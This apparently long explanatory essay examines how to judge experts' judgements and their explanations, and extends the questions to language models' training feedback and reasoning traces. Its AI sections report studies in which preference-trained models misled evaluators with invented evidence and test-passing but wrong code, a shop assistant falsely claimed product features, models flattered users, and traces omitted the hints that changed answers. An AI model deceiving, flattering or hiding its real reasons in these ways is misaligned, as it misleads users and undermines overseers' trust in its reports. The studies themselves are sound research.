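Accuracy is the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes. Predictability is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes. Match is how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one. Consistency is how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's judgements. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, predictability was .46, match .68 and consistency .77, which multiply to .24. The extra term added nearly .05, for an accuracy of about .28.

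A copy is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is just .68 × .46, or .31. It gains about .07 by being consistent and loses the .05. Clinicians of the time believed that the secret of reading these profiles lay in the pattern of the scores, which a weighted sum ignores. The .05 suggests that they may have been partly right, and that an explanation in terms of patterns wasn't necessarily empty. But their unsteadiness cost them slightly more than their insight earned. (Some of what the equation counts as inconsistency may be a steady use of patterns that a weighted sum can't reproduce, so the true cost of unsteadiness could be lower.)

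The effect also appears outside psychiatry. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled almost 320,000 judgements from 259 laboratory and real-world settings. Average accuracy was .55 and average consistency .80, and replacing the judges with linear models of their own judgements would have raised accuracy to .64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which people received feedback and found that the models still did better than the judges. They found no clear evidence that it mattered whether the judges were experts or novices.

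A listener who hears one explanation of one case cannot detect this kind of error. A psychologist who rates the same profile differently in March and in June can give a sensible reason each time. The only way to find the error is to get a second judgement of the same case, preferably after the expert has forgotten the first. Averaging several experts' independent answers reduces the error, because their lapses partly cancel out. The averaged judgements of Goldberg's 29 psychologists had an accuracy of .35, better than the typical copy.

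Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people weighted the cues about as well, and about as consistently, in unpredictable settings as in predictable ones. So an expert can weigh the evidence sensibly, explain it honestly and still be wrong most of the time because the evidence is weak. People learned best when someone told them how the cues relate to the outcome, rather than just showing them outcomes. An expert who has seen few outcomes may therefore have learned from a profession that recorded many, as medical students do. But a profession can also pass on mistakes, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries, so it must have checked what it teaches.

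### Political experts and the people television invites

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts whose work consists mainly of explaining. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from them, asking for the probabilities of possible futures, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, slower or at the same rate. He then waited years to see what happened.

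Kahneman and Klein write that the highly educated specialists in Tetlock's study did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term questions. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than the specialists. Tetlock also found that style of thinking mattered more than credentials. Experts who explained everything through one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, were less accurate than foxes, who drew on many ideas and often qualified what they said. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they had the most material for building a case.

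The experts most in demand with the media were less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. This may reflect how the media choose experts rather than any effect of fame on judgement. Hedgehogs offer producers a clear story and a definite conclusion, while foxes keep qualifying their claims, and broadcasters don't go back to score the forecasts. If broadcasters choose experts for their confidence, and the more confident style is also the less accurate one, then a confident explanation from an expert on screen may have a likelihood ratio below 1.

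Luck can also make an expert look skilled. Larrick and Feiler cite research by Denrell and Fang (2010), who found that economists whose extreme forecasts came true went on to forecast much worse than others. An economist who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, and can then give a convincing explanation of why the crash happened.

Political commentators could be scored, but for many professional judgements nobody ever learns the right answer. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the term "respect-experts" for people whose status as experts depends on the respect of their peers, because no one can check their judgements against outcomes. They earn that respect partly through training, experience and a command of the profession's shared norms, and partly by making their judgements confidently and explaining them well.

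It is risky to treat an expert's reputation and explanations as separate evidence. If colleagues respect an underwriter largely because the underwriter explains decisions well, a client who is impressed by both the reputation and the explanations has counted much the same evidence twice. This overlap also matters for naturalistic decision-making research, which often relies on colleagues to identify experts. Fire officers can see whether one another's fires spread or go out, but where colleagues see only one another's reasoning, their respect may be weak evidence of good results. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons eloquently and consistently about the stars and could satisfy every other astrologer.

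Respect-experts may still be good at their jobs, because a judgement can be right even if nobody can check it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest choosing among them by their general intelligence and their willingness to look for evidence against their first idea.

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and McBride asked experts at workshops to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, and then scored the answers. The experts largely agreed about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated at .85 with their peers' ratings of them, and at .67 or higher in each of the five groups. But the ratings were a poor guide to who answered well.

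### Can anyone know in advance what is predictable?

The first question on the checklist is the hardest to answer honestly, because the reasoning can be circular. Someone can call a field unpredictable because its experts fail, then use that unpredictability to explain their failure. Kahneman and Klein come close to this with Tetlock's results. They admit that the outcome of his study was not obvious when he began. From the experts' consistent failure, they infer that the problem lies in the environment and that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible".

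They do offer a separate argument. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could have predicted how. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that span decades, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast of next spring's election, because the candidates are already adults.

Sometimes there is a better argument that needs no track record. Anyone can follow the case against stock-picking, for example, without looking at any investor's results. A formula that predicts new cases can also show that cues exist, without relying on experts. The predictability of .46 in Goldberg's data means that the questionnaire contained something worth learning, regardless of how well the psychologists had learned it.

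Failure is harder to interpret. Baseball scouts watched thousands of players and could look up how those players turned out, but Kahneman and Klein say the scouts were swayed by a player's appearance and insensitive to variables that mattered. Teams also overvalued speed compared with patience and power at bat, until analysts studied the statistics. Someone judging by the scouts' record would have thought baseball talent less predictable than it is.

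Something similar happened in political forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The forecasters could write their reasons, but their ranking depended only on accuracy. Each year the project named the top 2 per cent "superforecasters".

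In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70 per cent of the top forecasters kept their place the following year. If political forecasting were all luck, most would have dropped out of the top group. Forecasters' results in one year correlated with their results in the next at about .65, compared with .01 for Kahneman's investment advisers. About an hour of training in probability also improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, so at least part of the skill can be taught.

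These results are compatible with Kahneman and Klein's claim, which was about long-term forecasting, because most tournament questions closed within a year. Tetlock's original experts had also done somewhat better than chance when forecasting one year ahead, but their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. Whether there are usable cues depends on how far ahead the forecast is, so "political forecasting" is too broad a category to judge as a whole. The client should specify the time frame before asking whether anyone could have learned to answer the question.

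The tournament also gave forecasters clear, frequent feedback, which commentators almost never get. Every question had a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, every forecast received a score, and a keen volunteer could work through a hundred or more questions. Events may have looked less predictable than they are partly because commentators never scored their forecasts. A forecaster who has scored well for several years is worth listening to on whether a ceasefire will last until spring. Nobody has a comparable record on what the same region will look like in 20 years, though the forecaster's explanation of that will probably sound just as good.

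## Checking what feedback an AI model was trained on

A language model may have had far more practice than any human expert, but it got most of that practice in training. The checklist for experts still works if the user asks about that training. A model learns from up to three kinds of feedback, each of which encourages something different.

| | What the training encourages | How fast and clear the signal is | What the signal is about |
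|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Predicting the next word of a real text | Immediate and exact | What a writer wrote, right or wrong |
| Preference training | Answers that raters prefer | Quick, but only as reliable as the raters | How the answer reads to them, including any errors they notice |
| Outcome training | Results that pass a check | Clear, but often only once per attempt | The result, as far as the check covers it |

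Learning to imitate text can teach a model judgement when the text records how things turned out. A medical case report often describes the symptoms, the treatment and whether the patient recovered, so a model that predicts the recovery well has learned something about medicine. A merger announcement gives the reasons for the merger but not its results, so a model can learn to continue such announcements very well without learning which mergers succeed.

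In preference training, having people rate every attempt would be too slow and expensive, so developers collect a large set of ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use this reward model to score the first model's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the check used in outcome training need not be perfect, but must be reliable enough that a model that gets better at passing it also gets better at the real task. Even in mathematics, a simple check that compares final answers can reject a correct answer because of its format.

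When outcomes are slow to arrive, models get too little practice on many of the same tasks as people. A manager who learns after five years that a decision was wrong may have forgotten how they made it. A training program can store the whole attempt, but a developer can't have a model attempt a million mergers and wait five years for each result.

Users rarely know exactly how a developer combined the three kinds of training. They can more easily ask about the task, such as whether anyone could check thousands of answers to this kind of question and whether the check would catch a bad decision.

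### Preference training as a wicked environment

Preference training can be a wicked environment for a model, meaning one that gives prompt feedback but teaches the wrong lesson. It rewards being right when raters notice wrong answers, but otherwise it rewards whatever else wins their approval, such as confidence, detail or agreement with their views. In that case the model, like the physician who spread typhoid, keeps improving by the only measure available.

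Raters do seem to have these weaknesses. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that when they choose between a cautious, accurate answer and a confident, slightly wrong one, they often choose the confident one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the conditions under which a tilt in the preference data changes a model's behaviour. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.)

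*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The study used two small models, now long out of date. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and another built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. People checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own, so passing these two tests was a reasonable stand-in for their approval.

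People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The training barely improved the outputs' accuracy but changed the verdicts a great deal.

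| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that people accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The bottom row also limits the likelihood ratio. If people accept 41 per cent of wrong answers, their acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 2.4, even if they accept every right answer. If they accept 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, the limit is about 1.5.

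Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One defended the first option and then switched to the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited an argument's made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research as a reason to agree with it. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3 per cent and its error was easier to find.

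*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a simulated shop, where the AI assistant had a table of product features but the customer could see only prices. Before training for customer satisfaction, a small model, Llama-3-8b, told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted in 87.5 per cent of cases where it did and 11.8 per cent of cases where it didn't. After training, the figures were 97.8 and 67.9 per cent, so the likelihood ratio of the assistant's recommendation fell from 7.4 to 1.4.

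The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They conclude that the training weakened the link between those probabilities and what the model told customers more than it confused the model about the facts. If so, the model's advice, which is all a customer would see, was worse than its estimates.

### Where raters can tell right from wrong

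Wen and colleagues also trained their models by rewarding correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than after the original training. On the question-answering task, people found the arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure, because the training had rewarded only the choice of answer and not the argument for it. The model had become better at choosing answers but not at explaining them, a little like the neonatal nurses.

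The programs show that outcome training can fail in the same way. Passing two simple tests is an objective result, but a model rewarded for it still learned to write incorrect programs that looked right. The full set of tests worked better because it covered more of the task.

There is also evidence that preference training can improve judgement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored its replies without being given correct answers. On a test of 500 maths problems, the original model got 71.6 per cent right, the maths-trained copy 79.8 per cent and the chat-trained copy 79.2 per cent. On a coding test, the scores in the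 same order were 58.5, 82.9 and 82.3 per cent. Checked answers gave a clearer advantage on harder competition problems, where the maths-trained copy scored 14.3 per cent and the chat-trained copy 11.7 per cent.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness. Alternatively, the original model may have already learned most of the maths by imitation, and either kind of training was enough to get the model to use it. Much of the improvement in maths came from training on a thousand chat prompts, which is very few for learning the subject from scratch.

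These findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. Someone who picks the well-reasoned answer to a maths problem will usually pick the correct one, but three minutes is too short to check an argument about a long passage. Boudreau and McCubbins found the same divide between easy and difficult problems with human advisers. Preference training is wicked for judgement when raters can't tell good decisions from bad ones in the time they have, which is often true of the decisions people most want help with.

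### Which tasks give a model good feedback

The table applies the two conditions to six kinds of task. The first two columns are rough judgements based on the nature of the work.

| Task | How valid is the environment? | What feedback can training use? | Evidence of skill in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Very high | A computer can check every step | Very strong |
| Code | High for stated requirements, lower for whether a design will last | Tests, as far as they cover the task | Strong where tests exist |
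| Forecasting a few months ahead | Moderate | A clear score when each question closes | The best bots are close to professionals |
| Medical advice | High for some conditions, low for others | Known diagnoses, but incomplete data on later outcomes | Mixed |
| Business strategy | Often low | One result, years later, with many causes | Very little, because few people score it |
| Research choices | Uncertain | Experiments, and reviewers' opinions | Weak |

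AI models have improved very quickly at writing proofs. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems the models had not seen before. By August, according to forecaster de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), models could solve important open problems in mathematics. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, people can accept the result without finding the model's explanation convincing.

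Forecasting is a harder test, because the cues are weaker and no program can check an answer when the forecaster gives it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and bots built on AI models. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

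The near tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A client who hears that AI can now forecast as well as experts should still ask which system produced the forecast they were given.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion from a separate set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that AI models have not matched them in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that short-term questions limit the conclusions that can be drawn, and that a model which follows prediction market prices will change its forecasts whenever prices move, even when the market is overreacting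 to news. In its example, the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the US Federal Reserve when others reacted to the news, and they were right. If models do rely on market prices, some of their accuracy comes from the traders who set those prices. None of these results measures the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade.

In medicine, a model can practise on cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but whether a patient should have surgery now or wait may depend on outcomes that nobody recorded. Preference training can also make a model's advice worse by rewarding agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 study in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, but seeing how a model responds to a patient who insists on the wrong treatment is still a good way to test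 whether its training rewarded agreement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their main example, leading AI agents carried out research and wrote papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the work. These findings are initial, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. Reviewers' opinions are also a less certain standard than a computer's check. Still, the pattern fits the two conditions, because an agent gets clear feedback on whether its code runs and much less feedback on whether the experiment was worth doing.

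### Can skill carry over to tasks nobody can check?

By training on checkable problems, a model might learn general habits, such as breaking a question into parts or looking for its own mistakes, and then use them on problems that can't be checked. Yin and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares two models' replies to open-ended requests, the original model won 4.3 per cent of comparisons. Training on checked mathematics raised this to 29.9 per cent, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 61.2 per cent. More checkable questions didn't seem to close the gap, as a model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3 per cent.

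But the judge on AlpacaEval is a language model, and it rates the reply, not the results of following it. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the ranking stayed the same but the best score fell from 61.2 to 21.9. These results can't show whether a model trained on mathematics problems gives better business advice.

The forecasting results may be better evidence, because forecasts are scored against actual events. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters a year earlier, but thinks they are now close. De Neufville links this change to the same general improvement in reasoning that shows in mathematics, which would be transfer. But developers can also train models directly on past forecasting questions, since the answers are known, and the contest results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

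Developers can also try to create feedback where none exists by writing a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and having another model score each item. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) takes a related approach to open-ended writing, with rewards based on a reference answer. How well a model learns judgement from a rubric depends on where the items come from. A medical rubric might require the answer to ask what other drugs a patient takes, and doctors know from recorded outcomes why that matters. A rubric for business strategy would mostly contain what consultants believe. A model that scored well on it would please consultants, but its advice might still be poor.

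A model might also use weak cues to succeed where human experts fail, as the formulas that beat clinicians did. In *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) accept that chatbots may be better than people at finding such cues, although they doubt that chatbots are experts. They describe a study in which chatbots and members of the public predicted the results of football games and awards shows and rated their own confidence. The chatbots' confidence was as good a guide to their accuracy as the people's was, and sometimes better.

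The poor record of human experts therefore doesn't prove that a model will do badly. But a model needs many cases with known outcomes to find a weak cue, and it can find almost nothing in an environment with almost no validity. Unlike a formula, a language model may also answer the same case differently each time. One remedy is to have the model answer many times and take the most common answer, much as Goldberg averaged his psychologists' judgements.

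### The view that models only simulate judgement

Some critics think a language model has no judgement to assess, however its developer trained it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues this in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, published in Scientific American. He imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. In his view, a language model is in the same position because it reproduces patterns in text and cannot check them against the world. It can tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one only by its resemblance to other text. He and his colleagues call it "epistemia" when people can't distinguish simulated knowledge from real knowledge and take plausible wording as a sign of truth.

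In one experiment, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people. But the people referred to facts, past events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language.

This is a good reason to be careful with the models' explanations, but it doesn't show that their ratings were worse. Someone can reach a good decision by an unfamiliar method, or by one they can't describe. In Meehl's review, formulas usually predicted better than clinicians who had met the patients.

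Recent results also make it harder to believe that models can only imitate the sound of judgement. The proof checker Lean rejects text that merely resembles a proof. Forecasting questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a bot can't look up the outcome, although it may find other people's forecasts. If the models are only completing patterns, then pattern completion is enough to produce excellent mathematics and good short-term forecasts.

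*Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) offers a variation on this view, comparing language models to fast human intuition without the slower reasoning that corrects it. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. When a model writes a proof in Lean, it has to find steps that pass Lean's check. A defender of the comparison with intuition could reply that Lean supplies the correction, which explains why the finished proof is guaranteed to be correct but not how the model found it. Outcome training can also use checks like Lean's to shape the model itself, which the comparison with a doctor who has only read reports leaves out.

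The critics have a stronger case where models have had no such check, and in their warning about readers. A model can write about a company's next ten years as smoothly as about a theorem, and few readers will know how differently it was trained for the two.

Cash and Oppenheimer add a reason to be careful even in subjects where a model does well. People usually learn simple skills before complex ones, so anyone who can play a sonata can also play a chord. Language models don't learn in that order, and early versions of ChatGPT could solve undergraduate maths problems but often failed at simple addition. That example is out of date, but success on a hard task is still weaker evidence of competence at related, easier tasks for a model than for a person. Cash and Oppenheimer recommend Shlomi Sher's test of looking for the simplest things a system can't do. A client could start with a few easy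 questions from the same field whose answers they already know.

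## Checking whether the stated reasons produced the decision

Even a judge who has had every chance to learn a task can give reasons that had little to do with the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons produced the decision. Good and bad decisions can both come with faithful or unfaithful explanations.

| | The decision is good | The decision is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons produced it | Someone works out that the ball costs 5 cents by adding $1.05 and $0.05, and shows the sum | An eighteenth-century doctor bleeds a feverish patient to rebalance the humours, and says so |
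| The stated reasons did not produce it | A professor solves a puzzle because of a hint, and credits a mental image of monkeys | A shopper picks one of four identical pairs of stockings as the best because it is on the right, and credits the knit |

The doctor's explanation is useful even though the treatment is harmful, because someone who knows more can use it to see exactly what is wrong. The explanations in the bottom row don't help in this way. Both come from real experiments in which people seem to have believed the reasons they gave.

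### Reasons people give afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

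In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds of this hint, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Asked how they got the idea, most said something like "It just dawned on me", while a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

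Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons often look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and report that without consulting any memory of how they decided. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed what effect such details would have. The table gives correlations.

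| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, since it is widely known that good credentials suggest intelligence. On the other ratings, both groups made the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

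These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists criticised their statistics, reanalysed the job application data and concluded that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

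The stockings survey also shows only that position influenced the group, not which shoppers gave false reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who did, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 13 per cent of 354 swaps, and in no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned only later.

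The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. A few gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Three raters who did not know which faces had been swapped scored the explanations for detail, certainty and emotion, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for swapped ones. A listener therefore could not have used detail or certainty to tell whether the reasons were real.

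The effect also occurs with food and drink. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the swap when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure. But little depended on these choices, and a surgeon would presumably notice if someone replaced the planned operation with a different one. The experiments show that people can fluently invent reasons without realising it, but can't show how often this happens when nobody has tricked them.

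### What judges say they weigh

Professionals who make the same kind of decision repeatedly might know their own reasons better than shoppers do. A researcher can check this by asking a judge how heavily they relied on each cue and comparing the answer with weights fitted to the judge's ratings. Such weights, like those Goldberg fitted to his psychologists' ratings, estimate how much each cue moved the judgement.

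Nisbett and Wilson discuss Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that these professionals were recalling the rules they had been taught, which their decisions partly followed. If so, an expert's account of a decision may describe their training better than it describes the decision.

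Doctors may also confuse what they looked at with what influenced their decisions. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), researchers recorded which information 30 British family doctors chose to look at when deciding on prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what affected their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's age may sincerely say that age matters, even if it rarely changes the prescription.

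More recent evidence suggests that people have better insight into their own choices than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that varied in nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights that best fitted their choices was .80 in one study and .86 in another. In a similar study using real films, it was .57. The researchers also described the rental studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only .44.

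These participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by reporting their weights more accurately than observers could infer them. Morris and colleagues paid observers to work out the weights from each person's choices. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by .17 for homes and .25 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people weakened the results only slightly.

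The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they were choosing and later gave them a list of every attribute that varied. The position of a pair of stockings would not appear on such a list. People may know fairly well how they weighed the factors they were thinking about without knowing what else influenced them. An expert's claim that one listed factor mattered more than another therefore deserves more trust than a claim that nothing else mattered.

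Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found no trait that predicted it, and questionnaires about how much insight people have into themselves did not predict it either. An adviser who claims to know exactly why they do something may be right, but the claim is poor evidence that they know.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how a researcher asks for it. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, so thinking aloud during a task only requires them to put those thoughts into words. People who are asked for their reasons later may have to reconstruct them, and they can only guess at an influence they never attended to.

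Ericsson and Simon argue that most of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed encouraged people to guess. In many, the researchers waited too long before asking their questions. In some, they asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average, which people could answer from a general theory about themselves. In others, they asked how people would have reacted if something had been different, which people could not remember because it had not happened.

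Reports made at the time match people's behaviour much more closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated a rule before placing each card, and their placements followed the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave a reason for each placement, and the reason didn't fit on only 2 of 1,962 trials. These figures are probably a best case, because the tasks were simple and people were deliberately trying out rules.

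Even a good think-aloud report leaves things out. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, and steps they have practised until they are automatic may never enter short-term memory. Experts' reports are especially prone to gaps because their best knowledge is often tacit, so they act on it but cannot fully put it into words. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that a report is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A client can therefore ask an adviser to work through a case aloud before reaching a conclusion, and treat the result as a partial record.

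### The hint test for language models

A language model's reasoning trace resembles a person thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer. But the model also does a great deal of computation that never appears as text, so a trace can omit whatever decided the answer. Researchers test for this with a method much like the stockings survey:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
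2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the option the cue points to.
4. Read the traces from those cases and count how many say that the model used the cue.

A model's answer can also change by chance, so the researchers have to estimate how often it would have changed without the cue. Apart from this, the test is better controlled than its human equivalent, because a model can answer the same question with and without the cue and has no memory of the first attempt.

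Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in the trace 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that included it, so length was not a sign of a full account. More outcome training made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off with the cue still appearing less than 30 per cent of the time. Both models are long out of date, and these percentages may not apply to current ones.

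METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such results are less damaging than they look. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) A model can follow a professor's suggestion without any written working, so the suggestion need not appear in the trace. When METR made the cues harder, so that a model had to work something out before using them, the working almost always appeared. On this view, a trace is a good record of reasoning too complicated for the model to do without writing it down, but not of simple influences, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

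This matches Duncker's advice about people. A model's trace can help a lot with checking a long calculation, but it may not show whether the model recommended surgery because the patient seemed to want it. To test that, a user can ask again without the patient's stated preference and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Predicting a model's answers to altered cases

As models improve, simple cues mislead them less often, so the hint test yields fewer changed answers to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem. It checks whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if the explanation reveals how the model decides.

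In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then find another patient in the same medical dataset who differs in no more than two respects, such as age and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, sees the first model's original answer and guesses its answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compare both guesses with the first model's actual answer.

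The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions less accurate overall.

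Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Using the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion.

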